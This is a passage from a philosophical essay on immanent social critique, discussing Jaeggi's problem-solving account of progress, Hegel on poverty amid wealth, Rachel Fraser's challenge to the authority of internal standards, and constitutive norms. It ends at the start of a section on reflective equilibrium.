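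This may sound like a theory of human nature that a critic brings from outside. Ng replies that it sets out only formal conditions, which take different shapes in different periods, and does not describe a perfect life. She could add that every society consists of self-conscious living beings, so the relation is never foreign to the society criticized. That is true, but having a capacity does not settle how it should be used, since people can plan a massacre as self-consciously as a hospital. To say that a society *should* let all its members shape their lives, Ng needs to value freedom as well as describe it, and that value would apply even to a society whose practices had no place for it.

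### One reason or many

Ng thinks other critical theorists also depend on claims about human beings. In her view, Honneth assumes that people need recognition to realize themselves, and Habermas's idea of communication comes from a similar assumption. She would prefer them to state these claims openly and defend them in a modest form. Rölli (2021), in *The Immanence of Criticism*, notices the same tendency in critical theory and thinks it undermines the whole project.

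He calls such claims residues of idealism. Hegel could present earlier philosophies as steps towards his own because he assumed that a single reason was at work in all of them. Rölli believes that critical theorists have given up Hegel's absolute spirit but still want the unity it provided. He quotes Honneth on human history as "a process of the realisation of reason". He thinks theories of human nature offer a similar unity when they turn facts about how people live, work and speak into a foundation for knowledge. A critic who relies on either takes her standard from outside the practice she criticises, even if she calls it immanent.

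The charge fits some of these theories much better than others. Ng openly accepts the part about human nature, and Habermas's contrast between traditional and modern societies comes close to a story of reason unfolding in history. The charge applies much less to Walzer, who expects many moralities and thinks that moral progress, where we can recognize it, has mostly meant including people whom the old principles left out. Stahl also hopes for progress, but the rule in the office requires no theory of history, and the only assumption it requires about human beings is that they correct each other.

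Rölli himself proposes giving up the idea of one reason and accepting many ways of reasoning, each with its own history. A critic then has to translate between them. In the care home, the accountant talks about costs per bed, the carers about having time for people, and the residents about being left in peace. By translating between them, a critic may well show all three groups something they had missed. But next year's budget will pay for either another carer or a new lift, and she can't work out which to choose from the translations.

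## How a contradiction leads to a better norm

Stahl's complaint about Marx's critique of property applies to practical contradictions in general. Such a contradiction gives people a reason to change something, but usually no reason to prefer one change to another. The meritocrats could cap inheritances, stop minding that birth decides how well people do, or stop paying the talented more. Any of these would make their society consistent. Rahel Jaeggi's *Critique of Forms of Life* (2013) is the fullest attempt to explain what would make one such change better than the others.

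Jaeggi first had to argue that philosophers may judge forms of life at all. As Ebner-Landy explains in *Norm Smuggling*, Rawls and Habermas had recommended "ethical abstinence". They held that the state should stay neutral about how to live because citizens of modern societies disagree deeply about it. Jaeggi replies that this turns a social question into a private preference. For example, a mother who works an early shift can't decide privately that the nursery will open at six.

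### Forms of life as attempts to solve problems

In *Précis*, a summary of her more recent work, Jaeggi (2025) gives the example of a farming society in a drought. The food shortage is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no storehouses, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding.

Suppose custom in this society requires every household to give away its surplus at a harvest feast, and people despise anyone who keeps grain back. The custom is meant to ensure that no neighbour goes hungry, and in most years it works. In a dry year, nobody has anything left to give, and neighbours go hungry because everyone gave their surplus away in the autumn. Giving more conscientiously would make the hunger worse.

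Since Jaeggi treats forms of life as attempts to solve problems, she starts from the participants' own idea of a good solution. The villagers want everyone to eat as one another's guests, so a landlord who fed them in exchange for their fields would not have solved the problem as they understand it. A crisis begins when their own way of solving it fails. A new arrangement is justified if it solves the problem the old one could not and shows why the old one failed. A common granary meets both conditions. It lets people share in dry years, and it shows them that the feast shared out surplus grain but could not save it for later years. The villagers' norm of generosity changes too, because they no longer think that keeping grain back is always selfish.

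According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jaeggi denies that problems are objective in the sense that an outsider could list them and rank every society's solutions. People in each form of life understand their problems in their own way, but this doesn't remove the functional demands behind them. For example, the villagers need food even if they see the famine as a punishment from heaven.

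They could also have built a private barn for each household. Jaeggi accepts that a problem can have several solutions. She mentions that medieval Europeans brewed beer because clean water was scarce, while Koreans made soup. Historians doubt the story about beer, but her point doesn't depend on it. If several solutions would work, she needs a further way to compare them.

### What Jaeggi takes from Dewey, MacIntyre and Hegel

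The American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) held that people start to reflect when their habits stop working. They treat a proposed solution as a hypothesis and test it by acting on it, and they may have to revise their aims as well as their means. Jaeggi takes from him the idea that no solution is final, because a solution can create a new problem. For example, a guard hired to protect a granary may steal from it.

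Jaeggi relies on Hegel for the claim that forms of life help to produce the crises that undo them, unlike a drought, which can strike any society, however well it is organized. She also adopts his idea of determinate negation, but drops his claim that the series of forms has a necessary order and an end.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) asked how one tradition of thought can rationally replace another when each has its own standards of good argument. He answered that the new tradition must solve problems the old one could not, explain why the old one could not solve them, and keep enough of it for its adherents to recognize an answer to their own questions. He drew on the history of astronomy. Astronomers who put the sun at the centre could explain why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and therefore why their predecessors, who put the earth at the centre, had needed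 such complicated systems of circles.

MacIntyre's demand for an explanation rules out improvement by luck. If the farmers had ten wet years in a row, nobody would go hungry, but they would not understand the feast any better. An explanation also gives people a reason to prefer the new arrangement regardless of which side was stronger, whereas the ten-hour day in Marx's account depended on strength.

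Even so, one explanation can support several remedies. Once the villagers know that the feast could not store grain from one year to the next, they have as much reason to build private barns as a common granary. They may reject the barns because neighbours would no longer eat as each other's guests. But that reason comes from the norm they are revising, and some of them may now think that being a guest never mattered much.

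### Poverty in the middle of wealth

The most discussed case of this kind comes from Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*. In his account, families once gave their members land or a skill, and supported those who could not work. Civil society, the sphere of work and trade, separates people from these supports and makes even families depend on the market. The individual becomes "a son of civil society", with claims on it like those he used to have on his family. So people depend on the promise of a livelihood through work, because they have lost their other ways of supporting themselves.

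Hegel then explains how an economy can break this promise even while it is flourishing. As industry expands, it divides work into narrow jobs, and people who can do only one of them depend on it completely. Those who fall into poverty lose their income and may also be cut off from education, the courts, health care and often even the consolations of religion. They can also lose the self-respect that comes from living by their own work. Some become what Hegel calls a rabble, people who are poor and also indignant at the rich and at society. He grants that they have reason to be indignant. Nobody has rights against nature, but within a society poverty becomes "a wrong done to one class by another".

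Hegel considers two remedies and rejects both. The rich, or old foundations such as hospitals and monasteries, could support the poor directly. The poor would then be living without working, which violates the principle of civil society and their own sense of independence. Alternatively, someone could give them work, but Hegel thinks the trouble began because there were more goods than people able to buy them, and more work would mean more goods. He concludes that, despite its excess of wealth, civil society "is not rich enough" to prevent poverty.

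Hegel's argument against providing work is weak. Hiring the unemployed to weave more cloth would add to the glut, but he also gives the public authority the tasks of lighting streets and building bridges, which produce nothing that has to be sold. The people hired for these tasks would also spend some of their wages on cloth, which would reduce the glut.

Anderson's *Hegel's Solution to Poverty* argues that Hegel had a solution to the problem, which many readers think he left unsolved. On this reading, welfare and regulation can go on indefinitely without ending poverty. Hegel's solution is to bring ethical life, his term for customs and institutions that people regard as their own, back into civil society, especially into how people consume. Hegel also wanted trade associations, which he called corporations, to look after their members, and he blamed some of England's poverty on their abolition.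 Corporations can help members who are between jobs, but they do little for people who never had a trade.

### Four ways out

By Jaeggi's criterion, a way out of this contradiction would have to give people who can no longer fall back on land or family both a living and a place among others, without making them depend on anyone's favour. It would also have to make clear why the labour market failed to do this.

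The society could guarantee work by having the state employ anyone who can't find a job. Defenders of the guarantee can explain that firms hire people only to produce what they can sell at a profit, and that a lot of useful work, such as looking after a park, makes no profit. The guarantee would succeed only if the work was useful. People whom the state paid to dig holes and fill them in again would have a wage and somewhere to go in the morning, but would know that nobody needed them. This solution changes the old norm, though it seems to leave it alone, because earning a place in society would now mean doing something useful, whether or not anybody was willing to buy it.

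A second possibility is to detach belonging from work. Everyone would receive an unconditional income, and people would count as full members of society because they were citizens, neighbours or parents. On this view, the problem with the old arrangement was that both income and belonging depended on work, so a slump took away people's place in society along with their wages. Hegel would object that an income without work offends self-respect, but it does so only while people base their self-respect on earning, which is the norm in dispute.

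His objection is more plausible as a prediction. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, sociologists found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books, although they had more time to read and the library had stopped charging a fee. They were very poor, so the study can't show how people with enough money would have lived. Still, it suggests that a society that stopped tying belonging to work would have to find other ways for people to be needed.

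The society could also abandon the promise and tell the unemployed that nobody owes them a living. Hegel reports that in Scotland the most direct measure against poverty had turned out to be leaving the poor to their fate and telling them to beg. Abandoning the promise removes the contradiction at once, but it fails Jaeggi's criterion because people are as hungry as before and have no family land to go back to. A defender could say that the society had learned that no economy can employ everybody, much as engineers learned that perpetual-motion machines can't be built. If that is true, the society has a reason to stop promising everyone work, but not to stop promising them a livelihood, which a society with an excess of wealth can still provide.

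Hegel describes a fourth response, which he thinks civil society is driven to adopt. It looks for foreign markets and founds colonies, where some of its poor can return to family life on new land and buy goods from the home country. But people may already live on that land, and the colonies will eventually build factories and need markets of their own. The colonists repeat the old solution somewhere else without finding out why it failed.

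Jaeggi's criterion therefore rules out colonies and begging, which a demand for consistency could not do. But it gives no reason to prefer guaranteeing work over making belonging independent of it, since either could solve the problem and comes with a reasonable explanation of why the labour market didn't.

### Learning without a destination

In *Progress and Regression*, published in English in 2025, Jaeggi emphasizes how people arrive at a solution. She understands progress as a continuing process in which people learn from problems and their experience grows richer, and regression as what happens when this learning is systematically blocked.

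Jaeggi agrees with the philosopher Philip Kitcher that progress is better understood as moving away from a problem than towards a goal. She points out that the inventor of the telephone was not working towards the smartphone. He solved one problem, and his solution led to others. If this view is right, we can recognize progress without first knowing what a good society is, and we find out what is good by making progress.

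For Jaeggi, a change for the better is not necessarily progress. If someone woke up able to fly, it would be odd to say she had made progress with her flying, because she would not have learned anything. Getting a practice working again is not enough either, since people can do that in regressive ways. In 1933 the German government tried to reduce unemployment by offering loans to couples who married, on condition that the wife gave up her job. This could lower the unemployment figures, but only if everyone disregarded what women had already shown they could do.

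A form of life is progressive, in Jaeggi's phrase, if it has "learned to learn". Its members can notice that one of their solutions is failing, work out what is stopping them from improving it, and change it. A job guarantee would pass this test if workers could report that their work was useless and get the scheme changed. An unconditional income would pass if somebody checked whether recipients were lonely and acted on the findings. Both would fail if officials suppressed the findings. By this test, a society has reason to prefer whichever solution it can correct more easily, and perhaps to try both on a small scale first.

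Jaeggi adds that solutions in different areas of life have to fit together. An increase in production that harms individuals or the world is not progress.

### Can learning be the standard?

The journal *Analyse & Kritik* published an exchange about the book in 2025. Several contributors objected that we can't tell whether people have learned something unless we already have some idea of what is right. Students of biology learn by coming to believe what is true. Someone who wants to close the borders may say that experience has taught him to want this, whereas Jaeggi counts border closures as a relapse, as Klement (2025) notes in *Functional Learning as an Ideology of Modern Society?*

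Jaeggi holds that "progress" is a thick concept, meaning that it describes and evaluates at the same time. "Cruel" works the same way, since calling a beating cruel describes and condemns it in one step. She is probably right about "progress", but this doesn't settle the dispute over borders, because the two sides disagree about what the word applies to.

Jaeggi's test is more useful for judging how each side holds its view. A party that blames immigrants for crime and dismisses every figure that contradicts it is refusing to learn, whatever it hopes to achieve. But two parties might both accept the figures and still disagree about how much a refugee's safety matters compared with keeping a town as it was. To judge between them, Jaeggi needs a view about what matters as well as a view about learning.

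Klement, a sociologist, also objects that several groups can each learn successfully and still get in one another's way. Nurses learn to give patients lasting care, while the hospital's finances favour quick and cheap treatment, partly so that the hospital can treat more people. In the work society, firms learn to produce the same goods with fewer workers, which creates the problem that everyone else has to solve. Jaeggi's theory suggests looking for a solution that works for all sides, but there may not be one.

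Klement illustrates this with one of Jaeggi's own cases. Equality between women and men gives women better careers, but men face more competition for jobs and more housework, and some of them may ask which of their own problems it solves. According to Klement, Jaeggi answers that people who block equality miss better solutions, and that the power that those who gain from regression hold over those who lose from it can itself be regressive. This answer helps a critic explain what is wrong with the men's privileges, but it does not offer a man who enjoys them, and has no wish to learn, a reason to give them up.

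Klement also doubts that learning can replace goals altogether. Doctors know which techniques to improve because they want to cure people. Klement thinks Jaeggi's theory can accommodate this, since people can also learn which goals to set. That seems right for most goals, but to learn which goals to set, a person has to notice that some turn out badly, and for that she must already care about something.

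### Who counts as behind

The American philosopher Amy Allen argued in *The End of Progress* (2016) that critical theorists had based their standards on a flattering history of Europe. On Allen's reading, Habermas and Honneth justify modern ideals partly by presenting European modernity as the result of a learning process. Societies that have not gone through this process then appear less advanced, a view that European empires used to justify ruling them. Allen distinguishes progress as a fact about the past from progress as a goal for the future. People can try to make their society more just without believing that it is already more advanced than all others.

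Jaeggi shares much of this worry. She rejects the idea that all societies pass through the same stages, an idea that puts some of them in what the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty called the "waiting room of history". On her account, there can be many learning processes, each starting from its own problems. We can say that Europe regressed when it turned to fascism because we are comparing it with its own past, but this does not mean we can place Europe and another part of the world on a single scale. She also mentions that many European advances are recent. Germany gave children an explicit legal right to a non-violent upbringing only in 2000.

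*Progress, Objectivism, and Philosophy of History* argues that Jaeggi avoids Allen's critique because her theory is formal, which lets her talk about future progress without claiming that one form of life is superior to the others.

This is true of overall rankings, but it doesn't prevent narrower comparisons. Jaeggi says her criteria for the quality of a learning process hold beyond any local context. If they do, someone can apply them to two countries and find that one has learned more about, say, preventing famine. She should accept this, because such a finding gives nobody a right to rule. An empire would do badly by her criteria anyway, since the people it governs can hardly correct its mistakes.

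A harder problem is that one country's progress may depend on what it does to another. A country that ends its unemployment by exporting cloth, as Hegel expected, may put spinners and weavers out of work overseas, and a critic who studies only the exporter will see a problem solved. Jaeggi says that a theory of progress can't be purely local, because the world market ties societies together. To judge whether the exporting country had learned anything, she would therefore have to consider the foreign spinners and weavers, although they take no part in its form of life.

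### People without a say

Inside a single society, too, some people may have no part in deciding what counts as a problem. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Jaeggi says little about who does the learning. She rejects the idea of a collective subject that learns as a person does, but she is also dissatisfied with treating a society's learning as just the sum of what its members learn. Part of the answer may be that institutions can preserve a lesson. The village will go on filling its granary after everyone who remembers the famine has died, but someone first had to say that the feast was the problem, and others had to listen.

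This cannot happen in the societies that Stahl describes in *Oppressive Forms of Life*, where a subordinated group has no part in interpreting shared practices. In such a society, nearly every man might have a job while nearly every woman keeps house without pay. Its leaders could announce that it has kept the promise of livelihood and belonging through work. The women might say that they work all day and still have to ask their husbands for money, but they had no part in deciding what counts as work, so under the official interpretation the society has no crisis.

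Jaeggi can reply that a crisis need not be visible to the people in charge. In a passage that Klement quotes, she requires that "conflicting experiences are not systemically blocked". The women's experience conflicts with the official view, and the society has no way of taking it into account. The society therefore fails her test even while its economy runs smoothly. This reply is strong because it lets her criticize an oppressive society that seems to work well by its own standards.

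It works less well against an attentive government. Suppose officials survey the housewives every year and find them bored and tired. They subsidize washing machines and improve the scheme after each survey. They learn a great deal from the women's experience and get better at learning from it, but they never let the women help decide what counts as work. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had this kind of case in mind when objecting that an oppressive form of life might count as rational if it is reflective and handles its crises well.

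To call this a blockage, Jaeggi has to say that the women are entitled to help interpret the norms they live by, and that being studied by officials is not enough. She seems to believe this, since according to the same review, she ultimately identifies emancipation with collective self-determination. This is a good standard, but it requires more than learning. The officials could agree that they still have a great deal to learn about housewives, yet deny that housewives should have any say in how the government uses what it learns.

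## Why an internal standard should bind anyone

The officials who survey the housewives can admit that they still have a lot to learn and ask why that obliges them to share power. Rachel Fraser argues in *The Limits of Immanent Critique* that immanent critics have no good answer to such questions. She grants them that a society can contain practical contradictions, but asks what is wrong with a society that does.

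Fraser sets three requirements for immanent criticism, all drawn from what immanent critics themselves promise. First, it must provide real reasons, so critics have to show that the world ought not to be as it is, not just that our norms have a history or suit the rich. Second, it must apply to whole societies, not just to the people in them. Third, it must use no external standard, so whatever makes the critic's principles binding on a society has to depend on something particular to that society. Fraser argues that a practical contradiction gives us reason to criticize a whole society only if the society is an agent. She also argues that nobody can explain where such reasons get their authority while refusing all external standards.

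Jaeggi answers that new norms get their authority from the way they arise, as solutions to a society's own problems. But a solution matters only if the problem is worth solving. A gang whose members keep shooting each other over the loot may work out why and agree on fixed shares. They have learned something by doing so, but they still have no good reason to rob banks.

### Can a society be irrational?

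John has a rule for updating his beliefs, but it makes him too nervous to update them. Fraser thinks John made a mistake in adopting the rule. John adopted it because he wanted to follow it, and agents shouldn't adopt an end and ruin their own chances of achieving it unless the damage serves another of their ends.

To criticize a society in the same way, we would have to say that it has ends, and Fraser doubts that it does. Nobody adopted the norm of accumulating capital on behalf of the capitalist economy. A critic might say that "aims at" is only shorthand for what a society produces when it is working normally. Fraser replies that a car engine normally produces heat and also contains a cooling system to limit it, yet nothing is wrong with the engine. The shorthand also undermines the critics' favourite example, that a society organized around paid work aims to give people a place through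 work but cannot do so. If "aims at" means "normally produces", the society could hardly aim at something it doesn't normally produce.

Even if societies have aims, it doesn't follow that they ought to be coherent. Fraser tests this with two cases from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In one, a government asks a panel of three experts about global warming. They vote on whether yearly carbon emissions from fossil fuels exceed 6,500 million metric tons, whether emissions above that level would bring at least 1.5 °C of warming within three decades, and whether that much warming will happen.

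| | Emissions exceed the level | If they do, the warming will follow | The warming will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but if the panel adopts the majority view on each question, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Fraser thinks the panel ought not to hold these views together. In her other case, a pollster puts the same questions to members of the public and finds the same inconsistent majorities. Fraser sees nothing wrong with this result, because each person polled is consistent and they have no project in common. The experts, however, have joined together to advise the government, which plausibly makes them a group agent. She concludes that demands for coherence apply only to agents. Capitalist societies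 look to her more like ecosystems than like people, corporations or clubs.

Two intuitions are weak support for such a general conclusion, and one could also explain them by the fact that somebody will act on the panel's advice. But this explanation is close to Fraser's. If a government based its climate policy on the poll, following the majority on each question, we would blame the government for the muddled policy, not the people who answered the pollster. This suggests where a critic might look for agents. A parliament that promises everyone a living through work and then passes laws that put people out of work has made John's mistake. That criticism applies to what the parliament did, though, and no parliament designed the labour market as a whole.

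Hegel could say more about why an internal standard binds people, because he thought social life belongs to "objective spirit", a kind of mind that doesn't depend on what any individual is thinking. Fraser suspects later critics still rely on this idea without admitting it. If they defended it openly, they would have to convince people of a controversial theory about what societies are, when they had hoped to start from what people already accept.

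Fraser also considers two ways of doing without it. One is that citizens absorb their society's norms, so an incoherent society makes its citizens incoherent. But the example of the three experts shows that a group can be inconsistent when none of its members is. The other is that society must be an agent because we hold it responsible for things like climate change. Fraser answers with the example of a mountain whose paths thousands of climbers have worn away. No single climber made a noticeable difference, so the climbers are responsible as a group, but strangers who hardly ever meet do not form an agent.

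Schafer (2022) makes a more promising proposal in *Practical Understanding, Rationality, and Social Critique*, an essay written before Fraser's. He points out that what people do in a social practice depends on shared concepts and attitudes about what to do, and is not merely similar behavior. He argues that a practice therefore aims at collective practical understanding, a shared grasp of what ought to be done that also leads people to do it. A practice that fails to achieve this is less than fully rational, and a critic can discuss the failure with the participants instead of only reasoning about them.

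Schafer doesn't need a mind of society in Hegel's sense, but he allows attitudes to count as shared when only an influential group has them, or when they exist mainly in an institution's rules. If only the accountants in a hospital understand how it allocates beds, it is implausible that the nurses share the aim behind the system. And even if everyone did, they could ask why an aim that comes with the practice should matter to them.

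### Blaming the effects

Critics could stop accusing societies of incoherence and object instead to the effects of practical contradictions. People crossing a bridge that sways in the wind likewise have reason to worry, even though the bridge is not irrational.

Critics might object to such contradictions because they make a society unstable. Nancy Fraser, for example, argues that capitalism depends on people raising children and looking after one another, and that its drive for unlimited accumulation undermines this work. If the damage goes far enough, accumulation suffers too. Critics might also object that a society raises expectations it can't meet, such as that people will find a place in it through work. These complaints are different because a government may be able to keep the peace by giving the unemployed money and psychological help, even though they still don't get the place they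 were led to expect.

Either way, the critic now relies on a principle, for example that societies should be stable. If the principle has no authority, a society's instability gives nobody a reason to change it. If it does have authority, the critic has to explain where that authority comes from, and Fraser thinks this can't be done without an external standard. It also isn't obvious that stability deserves any authority, since slavery in the American South would have been no better if it had been more stable.

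A critic might try to avoid the problem by giving up principles. Adorno wrote that "one ought not to torture" is true only as an impulse, when we hear that someone is being tortured, and that we shouldn't turn it into an abstract principle. Fraser replies that judgements about particular cases need authority too. "She should have answered that invitation in the third person" is about one guest and one invitation, but it binds her no more than the general rule of etiquette does.

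### Why accepting a standard is not enough

Stahl argues more directly that people committed to a standard have at least some reason to conform to it when no other considerations apply.

Fraser tests this with her arbitrary rule against matching socks. One morning she absent-mindedly puts on a matching pair and then notices. She thinks she has no reason to take them off, although it may be wrong to endorse the rule and break it. With S standing for the rule, the argument she rejects goes like this:

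1. It ought not to be the case that you endorse S and fail to satisfy S.
2. You endorse S.
3. So you ought to satisfy S.

If O means "it ought to be the case that", E means "you endorse S" and K means "you satisfy S", the argument has the premises O¬(E ∧ ¬K) and E, and the conclusion OK. It is invalid because the first premise rules out only endorsing S while failing to satisfy it. You can avoid that combination by satisfying S, but also by ceasing to endorse it, in which case you need not satisfy it.

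The conclusion would follow if we replaced the second premise with OE, "you *ought* to endorse S". You would then endorse S in every acceptable situation, and since you wouldn't both endorse S and break it in any of them, you would satisfy S in all of them. But endorsing a rule doesn't show that you ought to endorse it. Likewise, if a single agent's only reason for keeping a final goal is that it already has it, that doesn't show that it ought to have that goal.

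Fraser also considers a community committed to punishing women who have sex before marriage. Stahl could say that its members have only a very weak reason to punish these women and that moral reasons outweigh it, as he says of his community with a hidden norm of discrimination. Fraser thinks the members have no reason at all. She also objects that if moral reasons decide the matter, immanent critique is only an "easily overruled sidekick" to the kind of theory it was supposed to replace.

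Stahl had noticed the same gap in internal critique, which doesn't settle whether the foreign-policy officials in his example should change their policy or their ideals. His own account leaves the office staff with a similar choice. They can stay until nobody is left alone with the work, or they can stop giving one another cold looks.

He has a better case than the sock rule suggests, because other people rely on shared norms. Suppose Tom has stayed late three times to help Anna, counting on her to do the same for him. If she announces on the fourth evening that she no longer endorses the rule, she is treating him unfairly. But this is unfair because she accepted his help and let him count on hers, and it would be unfair under any office's rules. Fraser expects this kind of reply. She accepts that societies usually have some reason for the norms they endorse, and asks where those reasons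 get their authority.

Still, the office's rule affects what Anna owes Tom. In an office where nobody stayed late for anyone, she could go home at six without wronging him. Traffic rules work the same way. British drivers ought to keep left because other British drivers do, and because it is wrong to endanger people. That principle holds in every country, but it doesn't by itself determine which side to drive on.

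This matters because Fraser counts a standard as external to a society only if its authority there doesn't depend on any historically specific features of that society. By this definition, the rule that drivers keep left is not external to Britain. So a critic can find local standards that bind people, as long as she admits that their authority depends on a more general principle. That principle is external, and she would have to justify it separately.

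### Norms that come with the practice

The sock rule is easy to drop, so a critic might look for norms that people can't drop while continuing a practice. Philosophers call a norm constitutive of a practice if being subject to it is part of what it is to take part. Chess players must try to checkmate the opponent's king, and someone to whom this norm didn't apply wouldn't be playing chess. Politeness to the opponent is a good idea but isn't constitutive of chess. People can break a constitutive norm and still take part. For example, some philosophers think it is constitutive of assertion that we may assert only what we know. If they are right, liars break this norm but still make assertions.

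Constitutive norms seem to bind people in a special way. A builder can't sensibly ask why she should care whether her house keeps the rain out. If stability, say, were constitutive of societies in this way, the critic would have a standard that was both part of the practice and binding on it.

David Enoch attacked this idea in a 2006 article, "Agency, Shmagency". He argued against philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who hoped to base the authority of morality on what it is to be an agent. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", a being as much like an agent as possible but without the features that constitute agency. A shmagent could accept everything Korsgaard says about agents and still ask why it should want to be one.

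Fraser explains the objection with a game called shmess, which is exactly like chess except that players must try to get themselves checkmated. Suppose you are playing chess and have no reason to play it rather than shmess. If you try to get checkmated, you are playing chess very badly, but you are not doing anything wrong. If you had promised your opponent a serious game, you would have a reason not to do this, but it would come from the promise. Enoch makes the same point about toasters. If you want one as a paperweight, you needn't care how well it makes toast.

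A critic who calls stability constitutive of societies therefore has to say why we shouldn't have a "shmociety", which is like a society but free of that norm. If she cites another constitutive norm, the same question applies to it. If she cites anything else, the authority no longer comes from what is constitutive of societies. The objection also undercuts the appeal to social agency. Even if societies were agents and agents had to be coherent, a society would still need a reason to care about being an agent. Fraser points out that Jaeggi nearly concedes this by saying that norms within a form of life are valid only given some further account of what the practice is good for.

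Fraser describes two ways of resisting Enoch, in terms she takes from the philosopher Louise Hanson. We escape a norm's jurisdiction when the norm doesn't apply to us, as the rule about checkmate doesn't apply to someone playing cricket. We escape a norm normatively when it applies to us but we can break it without doing anything wrong, as with the rule about invitations. An immanent critic can claim that some of her society's norms are inescapable in one of these senses.

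Jaeggi's remarks suggest the jurisdictional claim. Players can leave a game, but we become part of families and economies "whether we like it or not". Fraser replies with Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which the regime of Gilead makes some women Handmaids, who must submit to sex with their masters. A Handmaid may have no way out, and submitting may even be prudent, but it wouldn't be wrong for her to resist. This reply seems decisive, because being unable to leave a practice doesn't make its norms binding and may be part of what is wrong with it.

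Defenders of Korsgaard's approach sometimes add that anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent, so nobody can question agency from outside. Whether or not this argument works for agency, it won't help a critic of the labour market, because people can ask why they should sell their labour without selling any.

The other claim is that some constitutive norms are normatively inescapable. Friendship is a plausible example, because it arguably includes the norm that people ought to have friends. Fraser is willing to grant this, but she points out that the Handmaid's norms are constitutive too, and nobody who wants to change society can accept every constitutive norm. Critics therefore need a way to tell which ones bind us, and it is hard to see how they could find one without claiming the kind of moral insight they call dogmatic in others. The source of a norm's authority is also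 a problem. If a hermit ought to have friends, a norm of friendship binds him even though he takes no part in that practice, so its authority over him doesn't come from his own practices.

Hanson is more optimistic about constitutive norms. In *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, Hanson (2024) argues that distinguishing the two kinds of escape shows that Enoch's objection "misses the point". She thinks the objection fails completely against norms of knowledge and belief and loses much of its force against moral norms. If she is right, the case that an internal standard binds people is stronger for Hegel's knowers than for Marx's mill-owners, because someone who claims to know that it is night may already be bound by the norm she then violates. Fraser, who works on the theory of knowledge, finds it "touching but bizarre" that social critics sometimes assume norms of knowledge and belief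 are more secure than moral ones.

Hanson's argument would not help the immanent critic of society, however. Hanson holds that one can accept constitutive norms and also be a robust realist, who thinks norms can be binding whatever anyone thinks of them. That may be a good combination, but an immanent critic who adopted it would be relying on the kind of standard she had promised to do without.

### Reasons that come from people's interests

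In *The Mechanics of Critique*, Michael O'Connor replies directly to Fraser. He denies that immanent critique has to treat a society's fault as a failure of practical rationality, like John's. He argues that critique gets its force from the practical interests of people who live in a particular social system at a particular time. He also thinks that critics mainly describe social realities in normatively charged terms, rather than apply principles to facts, and that when the terms are apt, people see their situation in a new way that connects with action.

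O'Connor seems right to set John aside. An unemployed weaver can have a complaint against the labour market even if the market isn't an agent and can't be irrational. His interest in making a living also depends on the society he lives in, since in another society he might have had land.

But a mill-owner also has interests, including cheap labour. If the force of critique comes from people's actual interests, the weaver has a reason to change the system and the mill-owner has a reason to keep it. This may be enough for a critic who only wants to address the weavers, but it doesn't show that the mill-owner is doing anything wrong.

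A critic could say that some interests count for more because they are people's real interests. In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, Gilabert describes people whose real interests a social order fails to serve as worse off than they "could and should be". "Should" depends on a view about how well people's lives ought to go. That view may well be correct, but the critic can't get it from the social order she is criticizing.

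To test O'Connor's point about charged terms, suppose a farmer houses his seasonal workers in a dormitory and charges them so much rent that by the end of the summer they owe him money and have to stay on. He calls this an employment contract, and a critic calls it debt bondage. The critic's term is the better description, and it may also change what the workers think they should do next. People can argue about whether the term is apt without first agreeing on a theory of justice, and much of that argument will concern facts, such as whether the farmer holds the workers' passports.

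The critic has a problem if the farmer admits that the arrangement is debt bondage but sees nothing wrong with that. She can then repeat the term, which he has already accepted, or explain why bondage is wrong. Her explanation will probably apply to every other farm as well.

### What the diagnosis is still good for

Fraser ends by considering whether immanent critics could settle for evaluating a society without saying what anyone ought to do about it. But an assassin who learns that she is a bad shot doesn't yet know whether to take shooting lessons, because she first has to know whether she should be an assassin.

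Critics could also become social scientists who predict and explain crises. Rossi (2024) recommends something similar in *A Comment on Immanent Critique, Ideology, and Power*, arguing that critique should become a *Wissenschaft* (a science or systematic field of study) again and expose the most important power structures in society. This could produce very useful knowledge, but the people at the top of those structures could also use it to anticipate the next crisis.

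Fraser finds it most promising to keep looking for practical contradictions but stop claiming to know where the technique's authority comes from. She admits that this would give up much of what immanent critics wanted. When people ask her what to do instead of immanent critique, she says she doesn't know.

Critics who take this option would have to explain what gives principles their authority, a problem they had hoped to avoid. Fraser accepts that this is hard for everyone, but thinks that other philosophers at least have theories to work with. She mentions realism and also contractualism, which holds that principles are binding if reasonable people would agree to them under certain conditions. Hegel's followers object that we can't tell which conditions are right unless we already know which principles are correct. So external critics haven't settled the matter either, but immanent critics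 can no longer say that they don't need to settle it.

The technique is worth more than this retreat suggests, because a practical contradiction can transfer authority from one norm to another even though it can't create any. Suppose a meritocratic society gives surgeons' posts to the most able candidates. Whether or not anyone accepts the meritocratic ideal, there is a good reason to do this, because patients die under bad surgeons. If the critic can show that successful surgeons will use their earnings to get their own less able children into the profession, the same reason counts in favour of limiting what surgeons can pass on to their children. The limit gets its authority from the reason for selecting by ability, much as a valid argument passes truth from its premises to its conclusion.

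A critic who knows only that the society is unjust by Rawls's principle could easily miss this. She might propose scholarships for poor children, and the surgeons could respond by hiring better tutors for their own. To predict that, she needs to know how the society works. But someone who wants talent to win only because he likes watching winners learns from the diagnosis just that he will see fewer talented winners in future. It gives him no reason to care who operates on whom.

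## How reflective equilibrium revises judgements and principles

Many philosophers revise moral standards by comparing general principles with their judgements about particular cases. Where the two conflict, they change whichever they are less willing to keep. This method is called reflective equilibrium, as is the state they reach when the principles and judgements fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. Like immanent critics, its users start from what they already accept and may end up changing it, but they do not look for practices that defeat themselves.

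### From Goodman to Daniels

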